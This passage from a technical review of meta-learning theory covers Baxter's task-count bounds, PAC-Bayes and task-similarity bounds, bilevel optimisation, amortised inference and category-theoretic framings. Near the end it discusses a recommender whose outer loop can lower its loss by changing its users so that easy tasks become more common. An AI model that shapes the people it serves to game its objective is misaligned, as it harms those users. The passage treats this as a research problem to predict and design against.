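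These results weaken the standard image benchmarks as evidence for meta-learning, but they don't show that an outer loop is useless elsewhere. A photograph of a frog shows a frog in every task, so one set of features and labels can work for all of them. In Finn and colleagues' sine-wave problem, the same input has a different right answer in each task, which is why joint training failed there. In McCoy and Griffiths' languages, the same opening symbols continue differently from language to language, and training on the pooled languages also worked much worse than MAML. How much an outer loop adds may depend less on how varied the tasks look than on whether the same input has different right answers in different tasks.

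## Mathematical frameworks for meta-learning and what each leaves out

A good mathematical framework, unlike a definition alone, would let a developer work out in advance how many training tasks are enough, or which new tasks a learner will fail on. Researchers have built frameworks for meta-learning from statistics, optimisation, amortised inference and category theory, and each covers some of the cases discussed so far and misses others.

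### How many tasks are enough

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, describes a learner's bias as a hypothesis space H, the set of functions it can choose from. The outer loop has a family of such sets and picks one. It receives m examples of each of n tasks, and the tasks are independent draws from a distribution Q, which Baxter calls the environment. The true score of a bias is

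$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big[\min_{h\in H}\mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big]$$

where er_P(h) is the average loss of the function h on task P. The score is low if H contains a good function for nearly every task. The outer loop can compute only an estimate, êr(H), from its n training sets. For losses between 0 and 1, Baxter proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(H)+\varepsilon$$

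for every H in the family, provided that

$$n\ge\max\Big\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C}{\delta},\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\},\qquad m\ge\max\Big\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_n}{\delta},\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}$$

C measures how many clearly different biases the family offers. Cₙ measures how many clearly different sets of n functions it offers, where the functions in each set share a bias and there is one for each task.

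With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 130,000 tasks, even if the family contains only one bias, and at least 6,400 examples of each task. McCoy and Griffiths got good results from 25,000 languages with at most 200 strings each. Baxter's numbers are much higher than most real problems need because they are sufficient for any environment. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the requirements grow than for estimating their size.

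Suppose all the tasks share a network that has W weights and computes k features, and each task adds only its own final layer. The number of tasks, n, then has to grow in proportion to W, and the number of examples per task in proportion to k + W/n. With ten features and 10,000 weights, k + W/n is 10,010 for one task, 110 for a hundred tasks and 11 for ten thousand. The examples needed to learn the features are divided among the tasks, so with enough tasks, each needs only enough examples to fit its own final layer. For yes-or-no problems, Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form.

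The guarantee applies to the average loss across tasks. If that average is 0.05, up to a tenth of all tasks may have a loss of 0.5 or more, and the theory gives no way to tell which ones.

Baxter's theory also does not account for starting weights. A network with a given architecture can represent the same functions whatever weights it starts from, so by this definition MAML never changes the bias. Baxter mentions early stopping in a footnote and sets it aside. Someone could redefine H as the functions within reach of a few training steps, but the theory assumes that the learner finds the best function in H, and a few steps of gradient descent don't find it.

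### Adding the similarity of tasks

A prior can replace the hypothesis space, as in a hierarchical Bayes model that Baxter also developed. PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior too, but they don't require the learner to follow Bayes' rule. In ordinary learning, such a bound limits the gap between training loss and true loss. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's final distribution over models and a prior fixed before the data arrived. Versions for meta-learning add a second prior, over the meta-parameters. These bounds can reflect a bias that makes some models more probable without ruling out the rest, which a hypothesis space cannot express.

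Neither kind of bound depends explicitly on how alike the tasks are. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning*, derived one that does:

$$\text{average gap}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,(I_i+D)}\;+\;B$$

- The gap is the difference, ignoring its sign, between the loss in meta-training and the loss on a new task.
- Iᵢ measures how strongly the meta-parameters depend on the data from task i. It shrinks as the number of tasks grows.
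- D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the datasets of two tasks drawn at random.
- σ describes how widely the loss varies, and B is the error from having only m examples of the new task.

One of Jose and Simeone's examples has the same form as the insect problem in the first section, so we can try their bound there. In this case, D is the number of specimens per species, m, times the variance between species divided by the variance within them. With three specimens, that is 3 × 9/4 = 6.75. Jose and Simeone cap the squared error at c². With unlimited species, the part of the bound that contains D is c²√(D/2), or 1.84c². Since no loss can exceed c², the gap can't either, so the bound is true but useless. If the species means had a standard deviation of 1 cm instead of 3 cm, the whole bound would be 0.93c², which is hardly better.

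D also grows with m, because larger samples make two species easier to tell apart. But a learner with more specimens relies less on its prior, so differences between species should matter less. In this example, the bound moves in the wrong direction as the amount of data per task increases.

Jose and Simeone show that an average over tasks can hide large errors. Earlier bounds averaged the gap before taking its absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Jose and Simeone take the absolute value for each combination of training and test tasks, then average. In a simulation with four linear-regression tasks of six examples each, their measure rose as the tasks became more different, while the older one hardly changed. A meta-training score can therefore predict the mean loss on new tasks and still be far off for most of them.

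A more basic weakness of using a divergence between datasets to measure similarity is that it ignores the learner. If two tasks are both AnBn, but one uses the symbols A and B and the other uses C and D, each gives zero probability to the other's strings, so the divergence is infinite. Yet such tasks were similar enough for Goodale and colleagues' LSTMs that practice on some prepared them very well for others.

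All of these results assume that new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) drops that assumption. Its example is a health app meta-trained on one population and used in another. The meta-training data may include some tasks from the new environment, and the paper's bounds contain an extra term for the shift between the two environments. In the PAC-Bayes version, this term depends on the logarithm of the ratio between a task's probabilities in the old and new environments. The paper also turns that bound into a training objective, which can outperform simply minimising the average loss when there are few tasks and examples.

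The ratio is informative when the new environment contains familiar tasks in different proportions, but not when the tasks are new. In Bencomo and colleagues' modular arithmetic experiments, networks trained on odd values of m did fairly well on even ones, while networks trained on values up to 20 failed on values from 21 to 40. Every test task in both experiments had zero probability in training, so the logarithm of the ratio is infinite in both and can't distinguish the success from the failure.

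Some error remains even if the environment is right, because a learner may be unable to tell which task it has. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, derive PAC-Bayes bounds that separate this error from the part that more data can remove. In their example, a patient whose pain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 reports it to a language model on a ten-point scale. The best possible treatment decision varies around the true severity with standard deviation σ. Using only ten categories adds at least 1/(2400σ²) to the model's log loss, whatever its size or training. The argument is sound, but the added loss may be small and easy to reduce. With σ = 0.1 the minimum is about 0.04, and a hundred-point scale would make it a hundred times smaller.

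### Two nested problems

Many researchers define meta-learning as one optimisation problem inside another. Chen, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Limited Samples*, use this as their general framework for meta-learning methods:

$$\min_\omega F\big(\omega,\theta^*(\omega)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\omega)\in\arg\min_\theta G(\omega,\theta)$$

G is the training loss of the inner loop, and F is the score used by the outer loop. This form covers Engstrom and colleagues' choice of training data for a single model. Baxter's theory doesn't cover that case because it requires many tasks. Researchers mainly use this form to derive algorithms, including ways to compute metagradients, and to prove that a method converges.

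The definition fails if the inner problem has more than one solution. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its only training example requires them to add up to 2. The inner loss is ω(a + b − 2)², where ω is the weight of that example. Every point on the line a + b = 2 is a solution for any positive ω, so θ*(ω) isn't a single point. If the outer loss is (a − 2)², it is 0 at (2, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so F has no definite value. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) puts quotation marks around the outer "arg min" for this reason, and notes that people often run these algorithms on such problems anyway.

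In practice, the algorithm determines which solution is found. Gradient descent from (0, 0) arrives at (1, 1), while a start at (2, 0) stays there. Large neural networks usually have many solutions to their training problem, so much of what an outer loop achieves may depend on which one the inner loop finds, and the nested formula doesn't specify this. One convention assumes that the inner loop always finds the solution that is best for the outer loop, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it.

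Replacing the exact inner solution with the result of k training steps makes the problem definite again. The answer then depends on k. In the example with two tasks from the section on starting weights, the best start is

$$\theta_0=\frac{4\,(0.04)^k}{(0.64)^k+4\,(0.04)^k}$$

This gives 0.8 with no steps, 0.2 with one and 0.015 with two. As k grows, both tasks reach their solutions from any starting point, and the loss no longer depends on which one is used. If we assumed perfect inner optimisation in the outer problem, all starting points would therefore be equally good.

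*Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) analyses a related effect, in which the outer loop overfits to the number of inner steps used in training. For simple inner problems, it shows that a sufficiently flexible outer loop can compensate for an unfinished inner loop and reach the lowest possible outer loss. Changing the number of steps afterwards can't lower that loss and may raise it. VeLO's trouble with longer runs is consistent with this, though its inner problems are far more complicated than those in the proof. MAML's sine-wave network kept improving after its first step, perhaps because one set of starting weights isn't flexible enough to compensate fully on every task.

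### One formula for starts, rules and prompts

Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, offer a formula meant to include MAML, learned optimisers and in-context learning. They imagine predicting how objects move on different planets. The laws of motion are the same everywhere, so a learner can amortise that part of the work by learning them once, and then estimate only the local gravity. Their objective is

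$$\min_{\gamma,\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y,D_T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(y,\;f_\gamma(x,\,g_\varphi(D_T))\big)\Big]$$

The function g turns a task's data into a summary of the task, and f uses that summary to answer a query x. This is the working formula from the first section, with the learning procedure split into two parts.

To recover MAML, fix f as an ordinary network whose weights are the summary, and let g be one step of gradient descent from a learned start, so that φ = θ₀:

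$$g_{\theta_0}(D)=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_D(\theta_0)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives the loss after adaptation, averaged over tasks, which MAML minimises. For in-context learning, g returns the data unchanged and f is a Transformer with weights γ that reads the data and then the query. With log loss, the ideal solution to the objective is Bayesian prediction. A learned optimiser has a fixed f, as MAML does, but its g is a trained network that updates the weights several times.

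The split between g and f isn't unique, because any computation in g could move into f. The reverse isn't true, because g has no access to the query. Mittal and colleagues therefore adopt the convention that g does everything that doesn't depend on the query.

Their new method applies the trained part repeatedly, with a fresh batch of up to 100 examples each time. For each task, they assigned new labels to images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or to 100 classes from ImageNet. The table gives the error rates on new tasks:

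| What the trained part does | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 10 steps | ImageNet, 1 step | ImageNet, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates weights from gradients | 76.2% | 39.7% | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| Updates weights from examples | 43.9% | 36.6% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| Updates weights from both | 52.3% | 32.0% | 96.7% | 92.5% |
| Predicts in context | 24.9% | 9.7% | 43.0% | 12.3% |

The results only partly support Mittal and colleagues' conclusion that more steps consistently help. More steps mostly improved in-context prediction, but updating weights from examples got worse on ImageNet with more steps. Results were also mixed when a model had to infer the order of cause and effect among variables. And since each step brings a new batch, ten steps use up to ten times as much data as one, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from refining an answer and how much from seeing more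 examples.

They also compared a single amortised step with MAML and Adam on linear regression. After 100 steps, which took about 0.4 seconds, Adam reached a loss of 112 and MAML reached 44.7. The amortised step reached about 16 in 0.05 seconds. The speed is impressive, but linear regression has an exact formula, which would have been a stronger baseline.

A third type of learner trained both f and g. In principle it can do everything a learner with a fixed f can do, so it should have done at least as well. When its training and test tasks both came from the digits, its lowest error was 67.1%, and on ImageNet it was no better than guessing. Mittal and colleagues blame the difficulty of training two parts that depend on each other. The formula describes only what each type of learner could compute, so it does not predict this failure.

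The formula assumes that the task supplies the data, so in its current form it doesn't cover DiscoRL, where the reinforcement-learning agent's data depend on its own actions. It does include ordinary training, as the case where nothing is amortised. A formula this general makes methods easier to compare but rules out very little by itself.

### Learners stacked in levels

Category theory is the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them, where an arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C always gives an arrow from A to C. A functor maps one such system to another and preserves these combinations:

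$$F(b\circ a)=F(b)\circ F(a)$$

*High-Order Deep Meta-Learning with Category-Theoretic Interpretation* (Mguni, 2025) treats a learner as a functor from tasks to models. The arrows between tasks are changes such as relabelling or rotating images, and the arrows between models are the corresponding changes to them. A meta-learner F₁ maps learners to better learners, F₂ improves meta-learners, and so on. The whole system is the composition F_K ∘ … ∘ F₁, which applies F₁ first and F_K last.

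Each level k has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_k=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathcal{L}_{k-1}(F_k(F_{k-1}),T)\big]+\lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde T}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{virtual}}(F_k(F_{k-1}),\tilde T)\big]$$

A generator at each level creates the artificial tasks T̃ by searching for tasks that are hard for the level below, with a penalty for implausible ones. With one level and no artificial tasks, the framework reduces to MAML, which Mguni calls a degenerate case. The generator is the most practical idea in the paper, and someone could build it without category theory.

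If the functor condition holds, swapping the labels "frog" and "boat" before training should give the same model as swapping the outputs after training. A real network may not satisfy this, since the weights for its two outputs usually start at different values. Researchers could measure the discrepancy and test whether it predicts poor transfer, but Mguni assumes the condition holds. The paper's examples, on differential equations, games and reinforcement learning, describe possible uses of the framework but report no measurements. The paper also defines a meta-learner in several ways, including as a functor and as a natural transformation (a systematic way to turn one functor into another), which are different kinds of mathematical object.

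Mguni also relies on the Yoneda lemma, which says that the arrows into an object determine it completely. Mguni takes this to mean that researchers can understand an opaque learner from its responses across many tasks. But the lemma requires every arrow, and researchers can test only a finite number of tasks. An LSTM in the modular-arithmetic experiment had the lowest error on familiar functions and the highest on unfamiliar ones, so even many tests would have been misleading if they had all used familiar functions.

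Older work in category theory has a more modest aim and a clearer result. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) describes a construction in which a learner has four parts: a set of parameters, a function that computes outputs, a rule that updates the parameters, and a "request" function that passes a target back to whatever supplied the input. Two learners joined in series make another learner of the same kind, and the request function lets backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, run through both. This theory explains how the parts of one model learn together, but not which bias they will acquire.

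### What no free lunch rules out

As the first section explained, no learning algorithm beats another on average over all possible problems. Learning the bias from earlier tasks doesn't get round this. Suppose every task assigns labels 0 and 1 to a set of inputs, and all assignments are equally likely in every task. For an input whose label the learner hasn't been given,

$$P(y=1\mid D_1,\ldots,D_n,D)=\tfrac12$$

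where D₁ to Dₙ are the data from earlier tasks and D is what the learner knows about the new one. The error is 50% after a million tasks, as it was after none.

Baxter's theorem holds even in this environment because it guarantees only that the score on the training tasks is close to the score on new ones, and both can be bad. Here, a small hypothesis space contains no good function for most tasks, and a space large enough to contain one is too large for the learner to find it from a few examples. Meta-learning therefore succeeds only if the tasks have something in common, although Baxter's bound does not assume this.

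The assumption that tasks are independent also affects what can be learned from past tasks. Suppose that in each of the first thousand tasks, the second input has the same label as the first. This is excellent evidence about the next task if the tasks are independent draws from one source, but no evidence if every sequence of tasks is equally likely. Meta-learning thus replaces an assumption about one problem with an assumption about how problems are generated.

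### What a unified account would need

A unified account would first need a definition of a task that still holds when the same data are divided differently. Chen and colleagues define a task by a loss function and a distribution that generates data, but this doesn't specify which data belong to the same task. Baxter notes that the same photographs of faces can be treated as one problem with many labels or as many yes-or-no problems. Only the second version gives a guarantee about new faces, even though both use the same data.

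The Bayesian account of in-context learning comes closest here because its ideal learner depends only on the distribution of whole sequences, so nobody has to label the tasks. Bruno de Finetti's theorem goes further for data whose order doesn't matter. Any infinite sequence of such data behaves as if someone had picked a hidden source and then drawn every item from it independently, so the structure of the data identifies the source. Neither result determines whether the museum from the last section should sort its insects by species or by genus before training, and the ideal learner depends on that choice. Mguni's levels could at least represent both groupings at once.

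The account would also need a distance between tasks that predicts failure, and the learner has to be part of that distance. For a model with one weight, starting at θ₀ and taking one step of size α, the loss on a task with solution φ and curvature ρ is

$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,(1-\alpha\rho)^2\,(\theta_0-\phi)^2$$

This gives the correct loss of 72 for the Meta-SGD learner that overshot its third task. A divergence between datasets cannot give this loss because it includes neither θ₀ nor α. Collins and colleagues' analysis of hard and easy tasks is the closest existing result, but its main proofs are for linear regression, with some results for two-layer networks. Jose and Simeone's bounds apply to almost any learner, but the distance they use does not depend on the learner.

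To compare a bias in the starting weights with one in an update rule or a choice of data, researchers need to describe all three in the same terms. The amortised framework suggests how, since every learner in it maps a dataset and a query to a prediction. The difference between two learners A and B could then be

$$\Delta_\mu(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{(D,x)\sim\mu}\big[d\big(A(D)(x),\,B(D)(x)\big)\big]$$

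where d is a distance between predictions and μ is a collection of test datasets and queries. Lake and colleagues' comparison of a Transformer with its intended prior was a measurement of this kind. The choice of μ matters a great deal, however. The two Meta-SGD learners that fitted both training tasks perfectly have a difference of zero on those tasks, yet on the third task one arrived at 3 and the other at 9.

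None of the frameworks, as published, includes learners that change their own future tasks, such as Krueger and colleagues' news recommender. Nested optimisation is the easiest to extend. If the task distribution depends on ω, the gradient of the average loss ℓ has an additional term:

$$\nabla_\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p_\omega}[\ell(\omega,T)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\omega\ell(\omega,T)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\omega,T)\,\nabla_\omega\log p_\omega(T)\big]$$

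The last term measures how far ω can lower the loss by making easy tasks more common. An outer loop that follows the whole gradient would change its users as well as its predictions. Leaving the term out removes the incentive to change users from the gradient, but Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training showed that selection between whole copies of a model can bring it back. A unified account would have to predict which outer loops respond to the term, and designers would still have to decide whether they want that response.

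Guarantees outside the training distribution are the hardest requirement. Jose and colleagues' transfer bounds come closest among the statistical results, but they say little about tasks that never occur in training. A worst-case objective is an alternative:

$$\min_\omega\;\max_{T\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathcal{L}_T\big(A_\omega(D_T)\big)$$

The worst-case approach needs no probabilities, only a set 𝒰 of tasks that the learner has to handle. In the example with two tasks, MAML's starting point of 0.2 leaves losses of 0.013 and 0.051 after one step. Starting at one third makes both losses 0.036, which lowers the worst loss by about 30% but raises the sum by 11%. Any guarantee covers only the tasks in 𝒰, which someone has to choose, and no free lunch means that 𝒰 can't contain every possible task.

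### Whether one account is possible or needed

One could reasonably object that a single theory is neither possible nor needed. No free lunch rules out a single bias that suits every source of tasks, but not a single theory of how biases and sources fit together. Such a theory might be too general to be useful, though, and Mittal and colleagues' formula already has some of this weakness. People also use meta-learning for different problems. A developer choosing data for one model has no use for a distribution over tasks, while one trying to prevent harmful fine-tuning faces an opponent who picks the task after seeing the weights. Ordinary machine learning has made great progress with separate theories of optimisation and generalisation.

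This is a good argument against waiting for a complete theory, but a weaker one against requiring a common measure of bias. A developer who wants a model to draw a particular conclusion from limited data may be able to change its starting weights, its update rule or its training data, but can't choose sensibly between them without a way to compare the results. The comparison requires only an agreed set of ambiguous datasets, which researchers could assemble without first agreeing on a theory.
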